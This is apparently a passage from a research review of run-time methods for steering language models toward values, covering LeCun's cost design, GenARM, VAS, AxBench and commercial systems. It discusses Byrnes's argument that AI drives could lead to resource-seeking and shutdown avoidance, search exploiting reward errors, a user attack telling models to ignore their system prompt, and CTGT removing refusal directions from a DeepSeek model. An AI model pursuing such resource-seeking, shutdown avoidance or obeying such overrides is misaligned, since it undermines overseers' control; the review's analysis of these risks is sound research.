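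An answer might begin "I know how much your neighbours mean to you" and then recommend calling the police on them. A benevolence classifier could score it well for the opening alone. A blunt "Leave a note" might get a low score, even though the advice is more considerate. Best-of-N with such a classifier would then favour warm phrasing over considerate advice.

Scoring the decision itself requires predicting what would happen if someone carried it out. The person who asked about the dog can still ignore bad advice. But when an AI agent sends the complaint itself, the consequences are what matter, and a score for tone doesn't measure them.

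### LeCun's explicit costs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now chairs AMI Labs, wants to apply costs to predicted consequences. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, sets out a design that would work roughly like this:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A world model predicts the states that would follow from a possible sequence of actions.
3. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs check every state along the way.
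4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.

This would happen at inference time, so the system would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. A hard-wired intrinsic cost measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the agent or violation of a built-in rule, and a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The critic is a value function, much like those used to guide token selection.

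LeCun's proposal is a planning architecture, not a way of steering today's language models. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he calls generating many token sequences and rating them "a very primitive form of this kind of search". He thinks the search should take place among abstract representations of the world instead of words.

In his 2024 slides, LeCun argued against ordinary language models on the grounds that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is 37% for e = 0.01 and n = 100. The formula assumes that e stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Selection and token-level guidance can make both assumptions false. In the same slides, LeCun claimed that such models cannot be made non-toxic, but by October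 2026 he was saying that fine-tuning can stop them from giving dangerous answers, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

LeCun has described the guardrails both as costs to minimise and as constraints. According to a February 2026 statement copied in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), the system must obey them by construction. If they were only costs in a weighted sum, a gain on the task could offset a broken guardrail.

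### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to the 2022 paper in which LeCun introduced this design. He accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to write in the intrinsic cost, which is an open problem. LeCun's suggestions include hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying people's company and praise.

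Byrnes argues that the drives in the first group make an AI harder to control. An AI with a drive to avoid running out of power has a reason to secure its own supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

He then tries to make the social drives concrete with an example in which people label video frames for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the AI. A network learns to predict the labels, and the designers freeze it and install it as the intrinsic cost. The network might give a nearly perfect score to a scene of people strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the AI for keeping it running.

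The frozen network has to evaluate situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the AI has tried. A search for low-cost plans will tend to find those whose cost the network or critic underestimates. This is the same over-optimisation that occurs with text, but applied to actions.

In LeCun's defense, the 2022 paper was an early vision that left every module vague. His cost would also take the world model's representation as input rather than raw video, which might rule out some crude tricks. But people would then have to label abstract representations they may not understand. If the world model keeps learning, the meaning of those representations could also shift while the cost stays the same.

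It is fair to say that the field doesn't know how to write human values as a cost, and Byrnes seems right that making a cost immutable doesn't make it correct. In his slides, LeCun defines guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", which describes what they should achieve but not how. Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out a good cost, and he thinks one probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others.

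The argument is weaker for current run-time steering, because best-of-N sampling and KL penalties keep the output fairly close to the base model's. Byrnes sees some promise in a similar penalty on unfamiliar plans, but expects the obvious versions to stop an AI from learning or inventing anything new.

### Hand-written and learned costs

A hand-written cost function is easier to inspect than a learned reward model. Anyone who reads the two formulas for Schwartz's values can find the uneven weighting in one and the problem with irrelevant values in the other. Developers can't find the errors in a reward model with billions of parameters by reading its weights, so they have to test it on examples, which may miss some errors.

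Learned costs cover far more than word lists do. A list of hostile words would catch "sue" and "threaten" but miss "Make sure that dog never barks again". A trained network is more likely to recognise the threat. Its coverage depends on its data, though, and can be patchy, as with the classifier that was right about security only half the time.

A search can exploit errors in both word lists and neural networks. A word list's gaps are easy to predict because any hostile sentence without a listed word gets through. A network's errors are harder to predict, and developers may discover them only after a strong search has found them. Freezing the network lets auditors test a version that won't change, but its mistakes also remain until someone replaces the network.

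In practice, costs usually combine hand-written and learned parts. The reward for value profiles is a hand-written formula with learned ratings in it. A machine can apply a hand-written rule such as "never injure a person" only if a learned component recognises people and predicts injuries. LeCun's guardrails would likewise depend on a learned world model.

Somebody also has to set the weights, and the effect of equal weights depends on how finely the list divides each value. Abbo and Belpaeme give each of their ten values a tenth of the total. The 20-value list has four entries for universalism and one for hedonism, so equal weights would raise universalism's share from 10% to 20% and lower hedonism's from 10% to 5%.

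A questionnaire gives users more say, but the designers still choose the questions, the relevance ratings and the number of values to target. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* also warns that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so others could use the same profile to influence that person. The researchers call for informed consent that users can withdraw, and suggest that systems disclose when they have tailored an answer to a user's values.

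## How does it compare with fine-tuning and prompting?

A company can also make its assistant friendlier by fine-tuning the model once or by adding an instruction to the system prompt. Both add little or nothing to the cost of each answer. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, the better token-level methods have roughly matched standard fine-tuning. It is less clear how they compare with a good prompt, because the main benchmark for that question tested fixed steering vectors, which don't score the text.

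### Value Augmented Sampling

PPO trains a language model and a value function together. The value function has to predict the rewards of a language model that keeps changing, and its errors affect how the language model changes. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, suspect that this makes PPO unstable. Their method, VAS, trains only the value function, using answers from the frozen base model. The value function predicts the average reward of the possible completions, as in Controlled Decoding, which another group developed independently. At each step, VAS scores the most probable tokens (20 in the summarisation test) and gives every other token the average of those scores.

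The summarisation test used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and three separate rewards: faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. GPT-4 compared the summaries, with these average results:

| VAS compared with | VAS preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0 |
| PPO | 60.1 |
| FUDGE | 59.7 |
| PPO with a tree search | 57.0 |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1 |

PPO earned a higher reward than VAS on conciseness, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries 56% of the time, so PPO had probably over-optimised the reward. In a chat test, VAS beat DPO 55% of the time. PPO did badly in that test, but Han and colleagues couldn't get it to train stably despite trying three implementations and over 20 combinations of settings. The result is evidence that PPO is hard to use, but it doesn't show that a well-trained PPO model would do badly.

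The comparison with DPO isn't quite even either. VAS ran a second 7-billion-parameter network for every answer and learned from an existing reward model, while DPO learned only from the comparisons in the dataset. A value function with 1 billion parameters still beat the starting model 68% of the time.

### GenARM

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a second language model as the reward model. The reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to its tokens, so every token has its own score. Training uses ordinary comparisons of complete answers and the Bradley-Terry loss. During generation, the system picks the next token with probability proportional to

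p0(token | text) × pr(token | text)^(1/β)

where pr is the reward model's probability. This is the same multiplication as in FUDGE, with pr in place of the classifier's estimate.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can represent any preference over complete answers. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the tilted distribution, and the right constant turns the rewards into log-probabilities. Combining the two models token by token is still an approximation.

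In the main test, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. All the methods used the same LLaMA-7B starting model. The table shows how each run-time method did against DPO:

| Method | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 48.0 | 6.9 | 45.1 |
| CARDS, which selects short segments | 37.9 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| Transfer-Q, which drafts a continuation for each candidate token | 31.0 | 5.4 | 63.6 |
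| ARGS | 24.4 | 4.9 | 70.7 |

GenARM leads DPO by about nine prompts, which is effectively a tie. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the reward model and the DPO model learned from the same data and both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The other three methods clearly lost to DPO, so a designer can't expect run-time steering in general to match fine-tuning. In LARA's comparison, too, retraining with Safe RLHF gave the best trade-off.

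Xu and colleagues tested PPO only for combining helpfulness and harmlessness, where GenARM performed about as well as PPO models retrained for each mixture of the two goals.

GenARM also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared the results with DPO versions of the same models. GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement when the smallest Tulu model supplied the reference answers, but only 50% to 60% when GPT-4 did. Against GPT-4's answers, best-of-16 scored higher than GenARM on the length-corrected measure, although GenARM won their direct comparisons.

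### Steering a model without its weights

Like DExperts, VAS needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not the model's weights. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, using the five most likely tokens at each step. The task was to turn a request for a home into a series of commands for a property search. They trained a 1-billion-parameter value function on 8,000 such requests, with success or failure as the reward.

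| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone (% success) | With VAS (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the commands | 17.4 | 27.9 |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8 | 84.5 |

Han and colleagues also compared prompting directly with VAS, which steers the model with a run-time objective. Adding one example to the prompt raised the success rate by 45 points, while VAS alone raised it by about 10. Using both worked best, so they are better seen as complements. This result covers one narrow task, and the comparison didn't include a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

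GenARM makes the more modest claim that it can steer a model that is too expensive to train. It combines probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so it suits large open-weight models better than models behind an interface that returns probabilities for only five tokens.

### Prompting against steering vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can follow an instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

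The benchmark used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and sets of 500 concepts. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741 and the best steering vector 0.543. The commonly used average-difference vector scored only 0.239. The fine-tuning methods had just 72 training examples per concept, so these results don't show what fine-tuning on a large preference dataset could do.

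Later in 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues) introduced RePS, a better way to train the vectors. It uses pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. The vector is trained so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other, and removing its direction from the hidden state does the reverse. Unlike DPO, RePS doesn't penalise departures from the base model, because the desired answers are often ones the base model would almost never write.

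For the two smaller models, the table gives results from the layer where the vectors performed better. The 12B and 27B columns are for Gemma-3 models, tested on a different set of 100 concepts.

| Method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
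| Best vector in AxBench | 0.633 | 0.630 | – | – |
| Average-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |

RePS narrowed the gap considerably and beat prompting at this layer of the smallest model, but prompting won on all the larger ones.

Vectors work better than prompts when users try to override the instructions. In another test, the system had to stop the model from following 20 rules while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734 and the prompt 0.275. Placing the prompt after the user's message lowered the prompt's score to 0.135. The attack worked better on larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

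Several papers from 2026 revisit the comparison. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reran AxBench with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many separate features. These had originally scored only 0.165 on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to match features to topics, and the matched features steered nearly as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. They kept only the features that best matched a topic and seemed likely to affect the output, so the result only shows what the method can do for concepts that have a good feature.

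Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to the hidden state. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The prompt changed some tokens' hidden states strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method keeps one direction z but computes a separate strength for each token:

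new h = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

Training adjusts w, b and z so that the hidden states resemble those of a successfully prompted model. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and in giving models a persona. This is the strongest recent result for activation steering, but the method imitates a prompt and does not score the answer.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested three models on personality, sentiment and language features, and found that prompting worked best overall. Prompts scored about 3.0 on its combined measure, while RePS scored between 2.25 and 2.43. Steering vectors matched or beat prompts only for the broadest kind of request. The value-profile study also found that a prompt with selected values worked slightly better than activation steering.

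None of these methods uses a run-time objective, so the results are little evidence of how well one would work. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does apply AxBench's scoring to a method that follows a gradient. The task was to write for a given level of thinking, such as understanding or evaluating. The gradient method scored 0.950 for "understand", compared with 0.752 for an average-difference vector. This supports using an objective instead of a fixed vector, but it doesn't show how either compares with prompting.

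Benchmarks can also overstate the performance of methods that need tuning. AxBench picks the best steering strength for each concept using five of its ten instructions and tests on the other five. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks don't test whether a method stays reliable at one fixed setting, which is how a company would normally have to use it.

### A table of token scores

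*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a run-time objective with prompting. Its method, SWAI, gives each token a fixed score based on how much more often it occurs in texts of the desired kind than in other texts. For elementary English, "people" and "very" score highly. At each step, SWAI takes the 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5 relative to the rest.

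The main tests asked Llama models to rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels and online requests in a polite, neutral or impolite tone. GPT-4o then judged which of the three categories each text belonged to. These are the shares that matched the target:

| Method | Reading level, 8B (%) | Reading level, 1B (%) | Politeness, 8B (%) | Politeness, 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 49.5 |
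| GeDi | 39.0 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 15.6 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 15.6 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 79.2 |

Three human annotators recognised the intended reading level in 71% of SWAI's texts, so the effect is real. It also depends on which score the table gives each token, since shuffling the scores cut accuracy by 25 to 46 points.

The comparison with prompting is weak, though. An and colleagues used models that weren't tuned to follow instructions, and prompting them for a reading level worked about as well as guessing. A chat model would probably do much better with the same prompt. The study also doesn't compare SWAI with a fine-tuned model. It does show that an objective that takes very little compute can control style, but the text becomes somewhat less fluent. On the politeness test, the 8B model's perplexity was 25.9 with SWAI and 18.6 with prompting.

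### What each method costs to run

Xu and colleagues timed four methods on a single graphics processor, with a base model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each. The last column shows how many seconds each method took to generate 128 tokens.

| Method | Extra work | Extra memory | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reading the instruction | Stored results for the instruction | – |
| Fine-tuning | None | None if merged into the weights | – |
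| Fixed vector | One addition per token and layer | A few thousand numbers per layer | – |
| SWAI | Looking up 100 scores per token | One score per vocabulary token | – |
| GenARM | One reward-model pass per token | A second model | 7.28 |
| ARGS | Scoring 10 candidates per token | A second model | 7.74 |
| CARDS | Drafting and scoring several segments | A second model | 87.09 |
| Transfer-Q | Drafting 20 more tokens for each of 10 candidates | A second model | 130.53 |
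| Best-of-N | N − 1 more answers and N scorings | A second model | – |

The number of candidates scored is a poor predictor of the delay. ARGS scored ten candidates instead of one but took only slightly longer than GenARM, because a graphics processor can score them at the same time.

These methods still add computation. By Han and colleagues' formula, VAS with 20 candidates takes 21 times as much computation per token as a fine-tuned model if the value function is as large as the base model, and about 4 times as much if the value function has 1 billion parameters and the base model has 7 billion. Best-of-128 takes at least 128 times as much as a fine-tuned model.

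The relative increase in memory is also smaller for larger models. At two bytes per weight, GenARM's reward model needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which doubles the memory for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model but adds only a tenth to that of a 70-billion-parameter one. Steering towards several goals with GenARM requires a separate reward model for each. *PARM* (2025) uses one model whose parameters depend on the chosen mixture of goals, and *UniARM* (2026) also works towards a single model.

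Fine-tuning also takes extra computation at run time when users need different versions of the model. A company can merge one LoRA add-on into the weights, but to serve many add-ons it has to swap them during operation.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Steering costs less than fine-tuning until the number of answers reaches

(cost of fine-tuning − cost of training the scorer) / extra cost per answer

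GenARM's timings allow a rough estimate. Training its reward model took 12,162 seconds, and fine-tuning a model of the same size on the same data should take about as long. The reward model is as large as the model it steers, so it presumably accounts for about half of the 7.28 seconds GenARM takes per answer, or 3.64 seconds. The estimates below assume that training and generation use the same hardware and that fine-tuning a model ten times as large takes ten times as long.

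| Case | Fine-tuning (seconds) | Training the scorer (seconds) | Extra seconds per answer | Break-even (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, new 7B scorer | 12,162 | 12,162 | 3.64 | 0 |
| 7B model, existing scorer | 12,162 | 0 | 3.64 | 3,300 |
| 7B model, existing scorer, best-of-16 | 12,162 | 0 | 54.6 | 220 |
| 70B model, new 7B scorer | 121,620 | 12,162 | 3.64 | 30,000 |

A popular assistant would pass any of these numbers quickly. They are probably too low for a busy service, because generating one answer at a time leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so handling many requests together would reduce the processor time per answer. But even if the numbers were a hundred times higher, the last would be only 3 million answers.

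On cost alone, steering makes sense for experiments, rarely used settings and models that the company can't train. It also becomes more attractive when the target keeps changing, because ten strengths of the same objective may need ten rounds of fine-tuning but only one scorer. With a 7B model and a new 7B scorer, having ten strengths raises the break-even point from zero to about 30,000 answers in total. Prompting has no training cost and can change with every request, so a company would normally try it first.

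### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from small models, although Mitchell and colleagues applied emulated fine-tuning to models of up to 180 billion parameters in 2023, and Xu and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. The later comparisons with prompting used smaller models, with up to 9 billion parameters in AxBench, 27 billion for RePS and 8 billion for SWAI.

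The ranking could well change with model size. On AxBench, going from the 2B to the 9B model raised prompting's score by about 0.38 but the RePS vector's by only about 0.14. If run-time objectives follow the same pattern, results on small models will overstate their advantage over prompts. But it was also easier to get larger models to ignore their system prompts, which would favour steering where users try to get around a rule.

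The answers were also short, capped at 128 tokens in both GenARM's main test and AxBench. Xu and colleagues leave mathematics and coding to future work. Guided Speculative Inference steered reasoning on maths and science problems, but its main comparison was with other sampling methods, not fine-tuning.

A few results cover agents that use tools. The property search with GPT-3.5 involved only a short list of commands. Hwang and colleagues tested their sampler on longer tasks, with mixed results.

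## What have companies disclosed about their own systems?

No company appears to have published both a cost function for human values and tests of how well it works. Several companies sell or release systems that intervene while a model is running, but they vary widely in how much they disclose about these systems. The claims and mechanisms in the table are the companies' own descriptions.

| System | Claim | Mechanism | What the company has published | What an outsider can run |
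|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentat (CTGT) | Enforces a customer's policies and reduces false statements without retraining | Weakens a direction in the hidden state; checks answers against a graph of policies and facts | A formula, benchmark scores and a paper on DeepSeek | An API and a public playground |
| Kona 1.0 (Logical Intelligence) | Solves strictly constrained problems better than language models | Searches for a solution with a low learned energy | Blog posts and Sudoku results | A Sudoku demo |
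| Steerling-8B (Guide Labs) | Adds or removes named concepts without retraining | Changes the strength of concepts built into the model | A technical report, weights and code for running the model | The full model |
| SynthID-Text (Google) | Marks text as AI-generated without lowering its quality | Picks tokens in a tournament with pseudorandom scores | The algorithm and a live test | The method, on open-weight models |

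### CTGT's two mechanisms

CTGT is a San Francisco start-up that sells policy enforcement to banks, media groups and other large companies. Cyril Gorlla (2025), in *Launch HN*, introduced its Mentat API with this formula for changing the hidden state h:

new h = h − α × (h·v) × v

Here v is a direction associated with an unwanted behaviour, such as repeating a popular misconception, and α sets how much of that direction is removed. If v has length 1, h·v measures how far the hidden state h extends in that direction. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), h·v is 3. Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely and gives (0, 4), while setting it to 0.5 removes half and gives (1.5, 4).

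Unlike a fixed vector, this change adapts to the text, because a hidden state with no component along v stays the same. The change is exactly one gradient step, of size α, on the cost ½(h·v)², so the method is close in form to a run-time objective. But this cost only measures how strongly a feature is present, not how good the answer is.

The second mechanism compares factual claims with a graph of facts and policies. It doesn't need the model's weights, so CTGT can also offer it for closed models. In Kertai's *5 Q's with Cyril Gorlla, CEO of CTGT*, Gorlla likens the product to a spell-checker that splits a finished answer into claims and rewrites those that break a rule. This process edits the answer after generation instead of steering the model. Someone who tries the playground with a closed model such as Gemini is presumably testing only this mechanism.

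Gorlla describes the control as "deterministic". The formula always gives the same result for the same hidden state, but that doesn't guarantee the resulting text follows the policy.

CTGT reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b rose from 21% to 70% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and that the model scored 96.5% on HaluEval-QA, a test for made-up answers. One reader of the launch post asked whether a system prompt based on Anthropic's constitution had lowered every model's results in CTGT's benchmarks, and got no reply. If it did, the prompt was a weak baseline. Another reader asked for the research publications behind the product, and Gorlla's answer didn't name any.

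According to CTGT's Y Combinator profile, its "enterprise deployments" have prevented 96.5% of hallucinations and multiplied accuracy by up to 3.3. These figures may well be the public benchmark results, since 70/21 is about 3.3. If so, the hallucination claim misdescribes them, because raising accuracy from 90% to 96.5% eliminates 65% of errors, not 96.5%.

### The DeepSeek test

Gorlla and his co-founder Trevor Tuttle wrote a paper about removing censorship from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. According to VentureBeat, they ran prompts likely to trigger a refusal, looked for directions in the hidden state associated with refusal, and adjusted those directions during generation. The original model answered 32 of 100 sensitive questions, and the modified one answered 96. CTGT said the remaining four involved extremely explicit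 content.

Other accounts of the result differ. Gorlla told Kertai that the modified model answered all 100 questions. *CTGT Framework Sharply Reduces AI Hallucinations and Misinformation* gives the 32% and 96% as accuracy, which is a different measure because a model can answer a question fully but incorrectly.

A jump from 32 to 96 is too large to be chance, so what it means depends on the questions and the grading. VentureBeat mentions questions about Tiananmen Square and getting around firewalls, but doesn't give the full list, say what counted as an answer or say who graded the responses. Gorlla also said that the method worked equally well on Llama models and didn't reduce ability in maths or coding, but neither account gives figures for this.

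It is also unclear how many of the original refusals were political censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) describes R1 as refusing questions on sensitive political topics related to China even when people run it privately, and a model trained on R1's output could have learned to do the same. But CTGT's mention of extremely explicit content suggests its questions weren't all political. Some may have triggered ordinary safety refusals. If so, the method removed some of the model's safety training along with the political censorship.

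CTGT disclosed much more about a 2026 study of distillation, which involves training rather than run-time steering. The company tested whether a GPT-OSS model trained on DeepSeek's answers to finance problems would pick up DeepSeek's political censorship. According to Gorlla's *Show HN* post, it wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. Four AI judges scored the answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. The censorship didn't transfer. CTGT released the prompts, scoring rules and code, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* lists the study's limits, including that it covered only one pair of models. A similar release for Mentat would answer most of the questions above.

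### Kona and Sudoku

Logical Intelligence's Kona is the commercial system closest to a cost function in the sense used here. It gives each candidate solution an energy, which is low when the solution fits the constraints. According to the company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), Kona produces a whole solution at once, as a set of continuous vectors, and uses approximate gradients to repair the parts that raise the energy. It can also score partial solutions. Like COLD, which lowers the energy of a whole text, Kona works on a whole output, but it doesn't steer a language model's writing. The company's *Kona 1.0* page describes it as a layer beneath other AI systems that decides which actions they may take.

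The company's main public evidence is a comparison on hard Sudoku puzzles. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives the results after about a week of public access:

| | Kona | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 96.2% | 2% overall; 6.9% for the best, GPT-5.2 |
| Time | 0.3 seconds on average | Up to 90 seconds |
| Cost so far | About $4 | About $11,000 |
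| Preparation for Sudoku | Learned the rules in training | No fine-tuning |
| Running code | – | Switched off |

The other language models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, so the results describe the models of early 2026. Logical Intelligence switched off code execution because the models could otherwise have written a program that tries every possibility, which it says would have tested their coding rather than their reasoning. That is reasonable for comparing architectures, but a customer who needs a solved puzzle would let the model write the program. The comparison also leaves out ordinary Sudoku solvers, which are fast and always right.

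The company says that it didn't train Kona on solved Sudoku puzzles and that Kona learned only the structure of the constraints. Even so, Kona was trained for Sudoku, while the language models it was compared with were general models that received the puzzles as text. The comparison shows that a specialised energy-based model can be fast and cheap at such a task, but it doesn't support the company's broader claim that language models can't overcome their difficulty with Sudoku through more computation or practice.

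The result is even weaker evidence about steering values, because Sudoku has a perfect cost function. The number of repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of a full grid is zero only if the solution is correct. Searching harder for a low total can't lead to a bad solution, and anyone can check the answer quickly.

The barking-dog question has no such count. People may disagree about whether a note through the neighbour's door is considerate or cowardly. A learned energy function for considerateness would contain errors, so Kona's fast search would risk over-optimising it. Logical Intelligence says Kona can judge what is "valid, safe, and permissible", but Sudoku tests only validity.

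### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B so that people could steer it by named concepts. It is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. The package page, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, describes how the model breaks its hidden state into parts before computing the logits:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + a small correction

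The 33,732 known concepts have readable labels, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". The 101,196 unknown concepts represent whatever the known ones don't. Because the final layer is linear, raising a concept's strength changes each token's logit by a predictable amount. Setting the strength to zero removes the concept's direct contribution, although the unknown concepts may still carry related information.

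*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters judged how strongly each text showed the concept and how well written it was.

| | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Steering clearly works, but it lowers the quality score by about a sixth. Nguyen calls both steered scores high, but if the scale runs from 0 to 2, as in AxBench, the concept score is below the midpoint.

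Nguyen's harmonic mean of 0.997 also looks better than it should and isn't comparable with AxBench scores. AxBench calculates the harmonic mean for each text and then averages the results, whereas Nguyen's figure is the harmonic mean of the two averages. If half the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text had failed. Calculated the AxBench way, Nguyen's score can't be higher than 0.997 and is probably lower. The test also doesn't include a prompt or another steering method for comparison.

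Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that steering by concept can replace thousands of safety training examples. Nguyen's test measures whether a subject appears in the text, not whether steering can replace safety training. Strengthening a concept such as honesty might make the model write about honesty without making it more honest.

Guide Labs has released the model's weights and the code for running it, so outsiders can study it themselves. The model fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. The code has an open-source licence. The weights are for research and evaluation, and the company is still reviewing their licence terms. It hasn't released the training code, and the model isn't tuned to follow instructions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report, covers the architecture, training and steering. It reports that the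 model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering the released model could correct its medical mistakes. The model read descriptions of patients and had to recognise which ones needed urgent care. It missed 85 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. For each case, the researchers steered the model using the 20 concepts most associated with success on that kind of hazard, at several strengths.

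| Change to Steerling-8B | Missed cases corrected | Correct cases lost | Total recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| 20 random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Steering with hazard concepts worked best when they were switched off, which is unexpected if they represent the danger the model was missing. The result was also statistically indistinguishable from that of switching off random concepts, so steering here seems mainly to have disturbed the model. For comparison, steering Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model, with an average-difference vector corrected 19 of 79 missed cases and lost only 4 of 65 correct ones.

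This doesn't contradict Nguyen's result, because introducing a subject is easier than correcting a judgement. Triage is also a hard test for a model without instruction tuning, and the researchers graded answers by searching for keywords. They describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, although Guide Labs' own example is a legal concept. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a readable label gives precise control over decisions.

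### SynthID-Text in production

Google has changed how a widely used assistant picks its tokens and has published the method, although the purpose was watermarking. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which works like this for each new token:

1. A hash function combines the last four tokens with a secret key. The result gives every possible next token a series of scores that look random, each either 0 or 1.
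2. The system samples candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them up. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a tie is settled at random.
3. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a new set of scores, until one token is left.

Someone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether a text has more 1s than chance would produce.

The scores don't depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose the model gives "talk" a probability of 0.6 and "complain" 0.4, and there is one match. Both candidates are "talk" 36% of the time. They differ 48% of the time, and "talk" wins half of those matches. Its probability is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, the same as before. A friendliness score that always preferred "talk" would raise it to 0.84. A run-time objective is meant to produce this kind of shift, which the watermark is designed to avoid.

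For the live test, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with answers to 3,000 questions from the open-weight model Gemma 7B, raters had no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. The watermark added 0.57% to the time per token. Google then added the watermark to Gemini, where it was running when the paper came out in October 2024.

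The test shows that a company can alter token selection for millions of users with almost no delay. Steering towards values could be slower and could reduce quality, because a learned scorer takes far more computation than a hash and changes which answers people get.

### Other companies and the large laboratories

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 and describes them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Outsiders can use them to look for features to steer, but the autoencoders don't supply an objective for the steering.

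As of December 2026, no large laboratory appears to have said publicly that it steers a deployed assistant with a run-time objective for human values. Google researchers tested Controlled Decoding on PaLM 2, but only as an experiment. The lack of public statements is weak evidence that nobody does it, because a laboratory could, for example, use best-of-N with a reward model without disclosing it, and users would see only the chosen answer.

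## Why is a proprietary system hard to test from outside?

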